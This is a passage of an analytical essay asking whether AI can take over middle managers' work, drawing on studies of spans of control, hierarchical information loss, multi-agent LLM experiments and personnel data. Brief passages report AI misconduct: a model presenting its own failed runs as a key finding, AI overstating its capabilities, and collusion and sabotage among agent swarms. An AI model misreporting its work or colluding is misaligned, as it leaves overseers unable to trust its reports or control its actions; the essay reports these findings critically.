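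If that is right, a company could misjudge what its supervisors' time is for. Suppose AI answered every question that Southwest's ramp workers now ask. By Garicano's formula, their supervisors could take on many more people. But if the company enlarged the teams, it would lose the hours that supervisors spend working beside their members, which may be why those members ask so few questions.

Southwest and American also differed in more than their spans, and a company with good relations between staff and management may be more willing to pay for supervisors. The analysis linking coordination to departures used 12 months of data from only nine airports, according to slides on the website of IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

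Research in hospitals points the same way. *Communication Skills and Transformational Leadership Style of First-Line Nurse Managers* summarises several earlier studies. McCutcheon and colleagues found that inspiring leadership improved nurses' job satisfaction and patients' satisfaction less when the manager had a wide span. Holm-Petersen and colleagues found that a wide span had effects similar to those of a poor management style, so a good manager with too many nurses may appear to be a bad one. But *Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* notes that some nurse managers run more than one unit, so headcount alone is a rough measure of their load. Supervising 40 nurses on one ward is probably easier than supervising 40 spread over three.

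Most research on spans is correlational. It compares teams that already differ in size, which can mislead if they also differ in other ways. Gittell cites studies showing that companies use narrower spans where people depend heavily on one another's work, and small teams will look worse than they are if such work is also more likely to go wrong. They will look better if companies give their most valued teams extra managers. The experiments in randomly chosen stores showed what happens when managers pay more attention to their staff, but none of them changed how many people a manager supervised.

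### Feedback and hands-on work

Gallup has the broadest figures on how many people U.S. managers supervise. The average was 12.1 in 2025, up nearly 50% since 2013, according to Harter, while the median is still about six. 37% of managers have fewer than five people, and 66% have fewer than ten. Another 22% have between 10 and 24, and 13% have 25 or more. The share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which accounts for much of that year's rise in the average.

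Gallup focuses on engagement, which is roughly how involved and enthusiastic people are at work. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with one in four of everyone else. Team size made little difference to either figure. Harter concludes that weekly feedback matters more than team size, and suggests that a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes is enough.

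Those conversations would take 3 to 6 hours a week for a team of 12, 6 to 12.5 hours for 25 people, and 10 to 20 hours for 40. Someone who only manages could do this, but 97% of the managers in Gallup's survey also do some work of their own, and they spend a median of 40% of their time on it. Managers who spent more than that were less engaged themselves, and the problem grew with team size. Dorsey and Botha's player-coaches would face the same conflict between managing and doing their own work. Southwest's supervisors did plenty of hands-on work, but each supervised fewer than nine people.

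Working from home also seems to make large teams harder to manage. Managers who worked from home for all or part of the week were less engaged when they had more people, while team size made little difference to managers on site. Remote work gives Block the records its AI needs, but it may also make large teams harder on the managers who remain.

Gallup has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Harter argues that a manager's talent matters more than the span, and ends by recommending tools that Gallup sells for identifying talented managers and measuring engagement. The feedback result also has an alternative explanation, because the same employees reported on both their engagement and their manager's feedback, and people who enjoy their jobs may find the same conversation more meaningful.

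A Gallup analysis of 92,252 teams in 46 countries found that among teams of up to 19 people, the more engaged teams were more productive and lost fewer staff. Among teams of 20 or more, whether this held depended on the industry. The analysis compared more and less engaged teams of similar size, so it doesn't show how big a team should be, or whether a team of 25 does worse than two teams of 12.

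### Is three to eight a human limit?

Dorsey and Botha say the Roman army discovered over centuries of war that one leader can manage only three to eight people. That doesn't quite fit their own description of the army, in which the commander at two of the four levels directed ten units.

Modern spans vary even more. About a third of the managers in Gallup's data have ten or more people, and the managers in the Chinese spa experiment directly supervised between 10 and 20. These figures don't show that large teams are managed well, and American's experience suggests what may go wrong when a supervisor has 34 people. Dorsey and Botha's range of three to eight fits many teams. The median U.S. team falls inside it, and Southwest's average of 8.7 was just above it. But the range is unlikely to be a law of human nature, because the right number changes with the work, the experience of the staff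 and how much else the manager has to do. Hospitals therefore have reason to calculate it. *Optimising Nursing Management*, a study of Spanish hospitals, develops a tool for determining the spans of first-line nurse managers and the resources they need.

A variable limit helps Dorsey's plan because it means no fixed human limit rules out a span of about 18, which Block would need to have only two managers between the front line and the chief executive. But a manager's time is still limited. A player-coach who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on hands-on work has 24 hours left, or 80 minutes for each of 18 people. A weekly conversation of the length Harter suggests would take 15 to 30 of those minutes, leaving 50 to 65 for every question, decision and dispute that AI had not dealt with, and for any checking of the AI's work.

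## Can AI carry information through a company better than managers do?

If AI takes over passing information along, about an hour a week per person may be enough for Dorsey's player-coaches. But that work involves several tasks.

For example, a regional sales manager might hear from three of her ten salespeople in one week that a competitor has cut its prices. She collects these remarks and a hundred others from calls, emails and conversations, then filters out the ninety or so that her director doesn't need. She interprets the price cuts, deciding that the competitor is probably clearing old stock before a new model arrives. She also vouches for her report by telling the director that she has checked with two customers, and he knows whom to ask if it turns out to be wrong. A computer system could do one of these tasks well and another badly.

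### How much a chain of managers loses

Control loss is the share of an instruction or report that disappears or changes at each layer it passes. The economist Oliver Williamson used it in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms can't grow forever. A larger firm needs more layers, and every extra layer loses a little more of what the top intended. If each layer passes on a share r, and there are n layers, then:

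share that arrives = r^n

If each of three layers passes on 90% of what it receives, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, arrives. If the chief executive sends a question down through these layers and the answer comes back up through them, 53% remains after the round trip. The table applies the formula to the company with 10,000 front-line staff.

| Span | Layers between the front line and the chief executive | Arrives if each layer passes on 95% | If 90% | If 80% |
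|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |

Flatter companies do better in every column, but r may fall as the span grows, because a manager with 20 people has less time to listen to each of them. Two layers that each pass on 85% of the information deliver no more of it than three layers that each pass on 90%.

The formula also counts every loss of information as damage, even when the reader wouldn't have wanted to know what was lost. When a supervisor adds up ten sales figures and passes on the total, nearly all the detail disappears, but the chief executive gets exactly what she asked for. She would be no better informed if she received everything that 10,000 people had to say.

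### Why people hold things back

Some of that harmful loss comes from forgetting or haste, but much of it is deliberate. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and most had at some point not told their bosses about a problem that worried them. Their most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light, which could damage relationships they valued.

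Managers have the same fear about their own bosses, so a warning can disappear on its way up without anyone telling an outright lie. Suppose an engineer says that a product will miss its June release unless every test passes first time. The team leader reports that June is tight, the head of department mentions some risk, and the chief executive hears that the release is on track.

Good ideas can disappear in the same way. *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) compares two views of what a middle manager does with a subordinate's proposal. In a tall hierarchy, managers might send more proposals upward, because people higher up will reject the bad ones and nobody wants to reject a good one early. Or they might send fewer, because they worry about how their superiors will judge them and have little control over what happens next.

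Letting employees go over their manager's head can also discourage the manager from hiring talented people. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004), a theoretical paper by Guido Friebel and Michael Raith, argues that a manager who could lose her job to a talented subordinate has a reason to hire weak ones. If everything her subordinates report has to go through her, her superiors are less likely to notice who could replace her, so she can hire the best people with less risk to her job. The company hears less from the front line but may get better staff.

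An AI system that showed the chief executive everybody's work would remove this protection. It might also show which managers were hiring badly, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### The case for AI, and a trial in 66 companies

For recorded information, a system like Dorsey and Botha's planned "world model" of Block would reduce the number of layers in Williamson's formula to zero. It also has no promotion at stake when it reports bad news. Mollick, who studied the producers of video games, argued in October 2026 that models connected to company data let senior managers see more. The sales director could ask which customers had mentioned a competitor's prices and get an answer in minutes instead of waiting for ten regional managers to reply. But the director would probably then ask more questions, and someone would still have to phone the customers.

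*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how a more modest tool changed the time office workers spend handling information. The experiment followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise email threads, flag messages that needed a reply, draft answers and summarise video meetings. Microsoft's software recorded how long both groups spent on each activity.

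Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31%. The average saving among everyone given access, including people who seldom opened it, was 1.3 hours. Regular users still replied to about as many conversations as before. They also gained four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes.

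Time in meetings did not fall. Workers had spent 5.2 hours a week in video meetings, and access to Copilot changed that by about five minutes, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet people used Copilot most in meetings, mainly for summaries. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that people may have moved other work, such as brainstorming, into meetings once the summaries made them more useful. The main paper favours a simpler explanation, that anyone can change how they read their own email, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. The kinds of meetings people attended barely changed, which fits this explanation better.

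The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so whole teams had little chance to give up their status meetings. The half of the sample with more colleagues using Copilot didn't change their meetings any more than the other half did, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had the tool. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and AI has improved a great deal since the study. Dorsey and Botha argue that giving everyone a copilot makes the existing structure work only slightly better.

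A more serious limit for the question of control loss is that the researchers could see how long people spent on messages but not what the messages contained. The trial shows that AI can make written information quicker to handle, but not whether more of the truth reached top management.

### Facts that only one person knows

A company's records leave out a lot, including conversations in the car park. An employee who is afraid to tell her boss about a problem is also unlikely to put it in a shared document. Meeting transcripts will capture more of what people say, but only when they know they are being recorded. A good manager also notices when something is missing. If a salesperson suddenly stops mentioning a customer he usually complains about, the manager may call to find out why.

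Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to test whether a group can bring such facts to light. All the members share some facts that point to the wrong answer, and each also holds a fact that nobody else has. They can find the right answer only by combining these private facts, but nobody knows in advance that the others have different information. People are not good at this. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member knew.

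*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of AI agents on 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has a bridge and well-stocked hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and a shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the residents should drive to North Hill.

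Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent that had all the facts from the start chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The agents could evidently reason well enough, but they tended to agree on an answer based on what they all knew, before the private facts came out. To find the cause, the researchers changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
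|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with one agent summarising every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Summaries helped one model a lot but the other only a little, because a summary can contain only what an agent has already mentioned. Forcing the agents to disclose everything nearly solved the problem. Telling them to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy only to 46.7% in a separate test with GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

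People also struggled with three of the same tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models on the full set of tasks, closed about 60%.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better. But Li and colleagues found that models with stronger individual reasoning were not reliably better in groups, so general progress alone is weak evidence that the problem is solved. *Consilience* (August 2026) still describes the available remedies as partial.

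These results suggest that one central system would work better than a group of agents. A single AI system that can read every record is like the agent that had all the facts. But few companies would allow that, since some records concern pay, illness, legal advice or an unannounced takeover. Giving each department its own agent with its own access rights would split the facts up again, and adding more agents may make matters worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, Li and colleagues had only a few tasks for most group sizes.

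The company can at least program its agents to disclose the information they hold, which it can't do with its employees. The agents in these tests omitted facts but had no motive to hide them. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed did have a motive, and no communication rule would recover what they had decided to keep to themselves.

### When staff know that a system is reading

Even the existing records may become less informative once a company starts using them this way. An engineer who writes to two colleagues that the June release is hopeless does so because only they will read it. If the same message feeds a summary of the company that the chief executive reads every morning, the engineer may write something blander, or say it over lunch instead. People may also learn to report their projects as stuck if the company gives extra staff to projects the system lists that way.

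Dorsey and Botha trust payments data more than surveys. By the same reasoning, messages deserve less trust than payments when employees know their boss's software will read them, because writing a message costs nothing and may affect the writer's career.

People already choose their words carefully when speaking to their manager. But a manager also hears their hesitation and can promise not to repeat something. An AI system can offer similar confidentiality only if the company restricts what it passes on, and tighter restrictions mean the chief executive sees less.

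The researchers in the Copilot trial did not see what participants wrote, so they could not have detected any change in it. Participants also had less reason to be guarded, since they were using the tool to manage their own inboxes. People might behave quite differently if a system reported on them to their superiors.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

If each of ten regional managers misreads one report in ten, about one region will misunderstand any given report, and its manager may discover the mistake when she talks to the other nine. If a single AI system explains each report to all ten regions and errs just as often, one report in ten will mislead every region in the same way, and no region will have a different account that would raise suspicion. The average number of misinformed regions is the same in both cases, but the company that uses the single system is much more exposed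 to a bad decision that involves all of them.

A second AI system may not provide the missing doubt. *Consilience* points out that discussion among agents can amplify their shared errors or lead them to settle too early on a persuasive wrong answer. This is most likely when the agents run on the same model and read the same records.

However, a company can test a single system beforehand on old reports whose outcomes are known, which would be much harder to do with ten managers. It can also correct an error in the system once for everybody. Whether a shared system is safer than separate managers therefore depends on how soon somebody notices a mistake, and people who no longer hear other versions of events will take longer to notice.

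### Deciding what matters

The research group Epoch AI has used its own staff's work to test how well AI judges what is important. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee. In the October round, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

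The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. Two of their failures resemble problems in management reports. Fable 5.1 failed to filter information. It had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced an overcrowded chart, while a human designer's version was clean and simple. GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted its own results. In a pilot experiment, it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This error is more dangerous than the crowded chart because the numbers were accurate, and a reader could see the problem only by knowing how Astra had set up the experiment.

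AI has improved since, though unevenly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models had trouble picking out the key findings on research tasks, but two Claude models matched a contractor's work analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, so the weakness in judgment may not last.

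Epoch AI employs researchers, and a sales manager's weekly report is shorter and more routine than a research article. AI may already filter such reports well, particularly when somebody has specified what to look for, such as every customer who mentioned a competitor's price. The open-ended request "Tell me what I should worry about" is closer to what a director wants from a regional manager.

### What a company can hand over now

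AI is already good at collecting whatever is on record, which is one of the four things the sales manager did. It can also filter information when given clear instructions. It is less reliable at deciding unprompted what deserves attention and at working out what a set of facts means.

Vouching for a report is harder to hand over to AI, because its value depends on who does it. When the manager tells her director that the price cuts are temporary, he knows how often she has been right before and that she will have to explain herself if she is wrong. A company could keep a similar record of how often its AI system is right, but the system's own assurance is worth little so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had found. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human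 technique's gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so having the same model check the report would not help much. A person could check it, but the remaining faults are becoming harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and writes that its gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A person who has only a well-written summary probably won't see that it has missed the point, though someone who knows the customers may.

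For now, a company may gain more by running AI alongside its managers than by replacing them with it. Suppose three layers of managers deliver 73% of important news to the chief executive, and an AI system finds 60% of it in the records. Replacing the managers would lower the share delivered from 73% to 60%. If the company kept both, and what one missed was unrelated to what the other missed, only 11% of the news (27% × 40%) would fail to arrive. If the system found only things the managers would have reported anyway, the share would stay at 73% and the company would gain only speed. Real companies probably fall in between, because some of what managers leave out is in the records and some of it people were afraid to write down.

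## Can AI assign work and coordinate what nobody wrote down?

Even when a company knows what is happening, somebody has to split a goal into tasks and choose who does them, and the people doing them have to make their work fit together. AI can already split a precise goal into tasks. Choosing the right people is harder, and replacing the coordination that happens without anyone discussing it is harder still.

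### Splitting a goal into tasks

Project software has done part of this work for decades. Suppose the company that wants to open a warehouse needs four weeks to sign the lease. It can then fit the shelves, which takes six weeks, while it hires staff, which takes five. Training the staff on the finished site takes another two. The earliest opening is:

4 + max(6, 5) + 2 = 12 weeks

The software can calculate this and warn that a late shelf delivery will delay the opening, while hiring can run a week over without doing any harm. But the result depends on what people enter. If nobody mentions that training has to wait for the shelves, the software will predict an opening after 11 weeks. A language model can now draft the task list from a short description of the goal, and AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out work over many steps) can do some of the tasks themselves.

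One of the largest examples is AI agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under one researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model then reproduced such a proof with general tools and a shared database. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the time as 30 hours.

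A formal proof is unusually easy to divide among agents because it consists of many smaller results. An agent that uses one of them needs to know exactly what it states, but not how another agent proved it. The agents don't have to trust one another's work because a program accepts or rejects each finished piece, whereas no program can check whether a new warehouse is in the right town. Nobody had to choose the goal either, since mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

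Agents do less well when the work lacks this structure. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a well-defined request and result. They struggle when they must work as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. If a company replaced its managers with agents, the agents might therefore need something like a manager.

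Poor instructions cause many of the failures in systems that divide work among AI agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of seven such systems, which often did little better than a single agent on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from how the work was specified and about 37% from agents working at cross purposes. Today's models are much better, but they still need somebody to say what the company wants. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* leaves this to people, who set the strategy while the AI does the work.

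### Matching people to jobs

Which person gets a task matters more than which of 1,000 copies of the same AI model gets it, because people differ. Software already assigns deliveries to couriers and picking tasks to warehouse workers, but those tasks last minutes, while a person can stay in a badly matched job for years.

The best evidence on what managers contribute here comes from *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025), which studies the personnel records of a consumer goods multinational from 2011 to 2021. The records cover more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers in over 100 countries. The company moves managers to a new team about every two years to broaden their experience. Its executives say these moves have nothing to do with the workers in the teams, and Minni's tests support this, since a team's past performance did not predict what kind of manager it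 got next.

Minni counted managers as good if they had reached the first managerial grade by age 30, as 26% had. These "high-flyers" also tended to get better performance ratings later and better feedback from their staff. Minni calls the managers on this grade middle managers, but their teams averaged five people, most of whom probably managed nobody, so many of these managers were first-line supervisors.

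To isolate the effect of a good manager, Minni compared workers who went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with workers who went from one ordinary manager to another. Seven years later, those who gained a high-flyer had made 40% more lateral moves (changes to a different job at the same level, such as from customer service to logistics). They also earned 13% more and were no more likely to have left the company. Field sales staff who gained a high-flyer did better against their targets after three years, which suggests that the managers weren't just generous with pay rises, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

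In an earlier version of the paper, Minni (2024) reported 30% more lateral moves and 30% higher pay. The estimate for job moves has since risen, while the estimate for pay has fallen by more than half, so the direction of the pay effect is more certain than its size.

Minni estimates that the lateral moves explain 64% of the gain in salary grades, compared with 62% in the earlier version. Workers who gained a high-flyer manager received about 17 more grade increases per 100 people, and the moves would account for 11 of them. This estimate depends on strong assumptions, because people who change jobs may differ in other ways that raise their pay. On the other hand, it leaves out promotions and workers whom a good manager rightly kept in the same job.

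The timing also suggests that the managers helped people find better jobs rather than just motivating them. The gains kept growing long after the high-flyer had moved on, and workers who went from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager did no worse than those who got a second high-flyer. A company that cut these managers might not notice the loss for some time, because the extra moves became noticeable only after more than a year and kept increasing for about five years, and many of them took people to other teams. Daily Briefing's *The leadership skill that sets great managers apart* (2025) reports Minni's advice to reward managers for reassigning people well, not only for their own team's output.

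### What a good manager knows about people

An AI system could have read everyone's job titles, pay, ratings and training courses, which were already in the company's records. But one worker described how a manager noticed their interest in graphic design during a routine presentation and later arranged for them to lead the design of a campaign. The records would not have shown that interest. Ratings mostly measure how well people do what the company already asks of them, and they are little help in finding out what else those people could do.

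High-flyers seem to have learned such things by talking to people. In a sample of about 600 managers, they spent 19% more time than the others in one-to-one meetings with their staff, or about 38 extra minutes a week. That is seven to eight minutes for each member of an average team. Their effect was also larger when they worked in the same office as the employee.

AI would have an advantage over managers in knowing the jobs. This company had almost 1,000 job titles on its lowest grade alone, far more than any manager could know well, and a model could learn from ten years of job moves which moves had worked out. It would learn much less about moves nobody had tried, which matters because high-flyers were especially likely to move people into very different work, such as from computer services to manufacturing engineering.

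Little direct evidence shows whether software can make these matches inside a company. In 2018 the multinational introduced a platform where employees could list their skills and look for internal jobs, and another that offered short projects outside their own team, usually for one or two days a week. People who had gained a high-flyer manager applied for 50.5% more projects than those who hadn't. So a good manager seems to have made the software more useful rather than being replaced by it. Most of the manager changes in the study had happened by 2013, years before the platforms existed.

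Minni did not compare the platforms' suggestions with those of managers. A company could make that comparison by giving AI suggestions to a random half of its staff, but the answer would take several years if the effects were as slow to appear as they were here. The current models are too new for anyone to have such a result. The company would also have to persuade other teams to accept people with no experience of the work. At the multinational, managers recommend their staff for transfers and must justify those recommendations to colleagues.

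### How people coordinate without talking

After people have been given their jobs, their work still has to fit together. *The Firm as a Coordination System* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014) distinguishes three ways to achieve this. People can keep talking to one another. They can divide the work into modules with agreed connections, so that nobody needs to know much about the other parts. A formal proof is easy to share out because it can be divided this way. Or they can use tacit coordination, adjusting to one another through what they all know and can see, without discussing it.

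Tacit coordination depends on common ground, which is knowledge that people share and know they share. Suppose two colleagues both know that a client's office closes at four on Fridays. If each is sure the other knows it too, one can leave a contract unfinished at three and trust the other to finish and send it before the office closes. Otherwise, one of them has to ask. Even when the coordination is tacit, the shared knowledge can come from a written rule that everyone follows, which an AI system could also read.

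Srikanth and Puranam interviewed 32 project managers at two software services companies, one American and one Indian, about 60 projects. When everyone worked in the same place, teams coordinated mostly by talking. Projects spread across several locations were more informative.

| Projects spread over several locations | Relied mainly on tacit coordination | Relied on talking face to face |
|---|---|---|
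| All staff from one company (22 projects) | 82% | 18% |
| Staff from more than one company (20 projects) | 5% | 95% |

Within one company, programmers in different countries followed the same procedures and used the same tools, such as code repositories that showed who had changed what. Separate companies had different procedures and tools, so they put some of their people in the same office. Suppliers in this industry typically kept 20% to 30% of a project's staff in the client's country, even though wages there were much higher.

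Managers mattered because somebody had to choose common procedures and make people follow them. One project run from the United States and Brazil was delayed because the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. A new manager brought key Brazilian staff to the United States to agree on a process, then made sure the Americans followed it. On another project, a manager ended a long fight over two designs by choosing one, whether or not it was technically right, and telling everyone to stop arguing.

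The 60 projects were not a representative sample, and project managers may overrate procedures they enforce. But *Integrating distributed work* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2011) analysed a survey of 126 offshored business processes, and its results fit the interviews. They showed that building common ground is a different way of coordinating from opening communication channels or dividing processes into modules. The paper adds that companies may be investing too little in common ground.

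People with common ground know what their colleagues need, but they also have to be willing to provide it. Gittell, who studied the airlines, calls this combination relational coordination. It involves shared goals, mutual respect and knowledge of one another's jobs, which she found where supervisors had small teams. It also involves communicating often, promptly and accurately, and using the conversation to solve problems.

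Suppose a baggage loader sees that some bags from a connecting flight will arrive late. If he understands the gate agent's job, he knows she needs to hear about it now, but he may still say nothing and hope the bags turn up if he expects her to blame him. An AI system could tell him what she needs, and might even alert her itself if it tracked the bags. It is less clear how it would make him want to help her with the next problem, one that no sensor has detected.

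### A collision that never became a ticket

Suppose an online retailer's data team plans to move the customer database on Saturday morning, when few people shop. The marketing team plans to email a discount to 200,000 customers the following Monday. At lunch on Wednesday, someone from marketing tells the data team's manager that a competitor is about to start a sale, so marketing may send the email on Saturday instead.

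The manager realises that customers who click on the discount would find their account pages broken. She can't postpone the database move by a week, because the only engineer who understands the old system has told her in confidence that he will be in hospital then. But the head of marketing usually cares more about catching the weekend than about the exact day, so she suggests moving the discount to Sunday. Marketing agrees, and nobody records the problem in the system where staff log problems and requests.

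| What the manager knew | How she knew it | Would an AI system see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The database move is on Saturday | The data team's calendar | Yes |
| Account pages stop working during a move | Notes from the previous move | Yes, if it makes the connection |
| Marketing may send the email early | A remark at lunch | Not until someone changes the date |
| The engineer will be in hospital | A private conversation | Only if someone has entered his absence |
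| Sunday would suit marketing | Years of working with its head | Perhaps not, but it could ask |

The AI system would probably notice the clash once marketing changed the date, perhaps on Friday afternoon, which might still be early enough. But it might then suggest moving the database a week later, which would look harmless in the calendar even though the only engineer who could do the job would be unavailable.

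The manager was also lucky, because she would have missed the problem if she had eaten at her desk. A company with 50 teams has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of teams whose plans might conflict, and no manager can keep up with every team through conversation. Software can compare every calendar every night. It would miss plans that people had only talked about, but it would probably catch many conflicts that managers now miss.

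Her success left no trace in the company's records, because nothing went wrong. Executives who looked only at those records would not see that she had done anything useful, and an AI system trained on the records would have no example to learn from.

### When AI agents have to coordinate

If each team had its own AI agent, the agents would have to prevent such collisions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well pairs of agents do this on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but they usually required changes to the same or connected code. The agents could message each other at any time, but they worked on separate copies and couldn't see each other's changes.

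With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that exchanged a plan in their first message had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But being able to send messages did not significantly raise the share of tasks that succeeded. In one failure, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

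Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand to find the causes:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one of them ignored a direct question.

A manager deals with the two most common causes of these problems by asking whether one team has allowed for another's changes and checking that people have done what they promised.

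In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought one more feature that had to work, independent failures alone would have reduced the rate to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. Poor coordination would explain the rest of the decline.

Those models date from 2025, and Khatua and colleagues did not give the same tasks to pairs of human programmers. Their test also removed the shared view of the work that the programmers in Srikanth and Puranam's study relied on. The agents in *CodeCRDT* (2025) do have a shared view. They watch the same code as it changes and claim tasks from a common list, so no two take the same task. Across 600 trials, 5% to 10% of the work still had semantic conflicts, in which the text of the code merges cleanly but the parts don't make sense together. Whether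 having several agents work at once helped depended on the task.

Another possible remedy, used in *AECP* (2026), is to record what each agent has committed to and check the finished code against it. Engineers have also spent decades on similar problems with computers that work on shared data at the same time, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that their theories can help predict how teams of agents will behave. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary computers exchange messages in fixed formats, while agents write in natural language, which can be ambiguous. An agent can also produce a wrong answer that looks right.

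Better models have not eliminated these problems. Anthropic still found coordination failures, along with collusion and sabotage, in its August 2026 experiments with swarms of Claude agents. Yet three months later, 1,000 agents completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The number of agents therefore seems to matter less than whether they can see the state of the work and whether something reliable checks each piece. Companies can arrange this more easily for software than for a marketing campaign.

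### Does remote work leave less unwritten?

Dorsey and Botha can answer the lunch example by pointing out that Block works remotely, so the remark about the email would probably have been a chat message, which its AI could have read on Wednesday. Srikanth and Puranam's interviews give this argument some support. When a company's programmers worked far apart, they relied less on conversation and more on procedures and shared tools, both of which software can read.

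But remote work can also prevent the remark from being made. The person from marketing mentioned the email because the two of them happened to be having lunch. At home, the same person might have waited until the plan was firm before telling anyone outside the team, and until then there would be nothing to overhear or read. The engineer would still have told his manager about the hospital in private, probably in a call that nobody recorded.

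A company's records also cover less of its work with outsiders. Almost all the projects that involved several companies depended on people meeting face to face, because the companies had no common procedures or tools. Such projects may depend less on this now, since none of those studied used video calls much and remote working has improved a lot since 2014. But a supplier is still unlikely to let a customer's AI read its internal messages.

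Even good records need people to maintain the common ground that makes them useful. Nine of the multi-site projects had closely connected work but no uniform coding procedures, and all nine had coordination problems. If Block removed the managers who enforce such procedures, each team might develop its own, and the records would become harder for people and AI to interpret. Software could point out where two teams' methods had diverged, but someone would still have to decide which team should change.

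## Can AI train and coach people as managers do?

New employees learn much of a company's procedures from managers and experienced colleagues. At an insurer, for example, a manager teaches a trainee to read a policy and gives her feedback on her letters to customers. He lets her listen while he decides whether to pay a doubtful claim, so that she sees how he exercises judgment. When a better job comes up in another department, he recommends her for it, which is known as sponsorship. Researchers have measured teaching and feedback much more thoroughly than judgment and sponsorship, and AI is also further along in teaching and giving feedback.

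### Do good bosses teach or motivate?

Lazear, Shaw and Stanton found in *The Value of Bosses* (2015) that replacing a boss in the bottom 10% with one in the top 10% raises a nine-person team's output more than adding a tenth worker would. Their data from 2006 to 2010 cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses, all first-line supervisors, at a large services company whose computers timed every transaction. In a 2012 draft, Lazear and colleagues put the gain at about 1.3 transactions an hour for each worker. That is about 11.7 an hour for a team of nine, compared with the 10.3 that an average worker handled.

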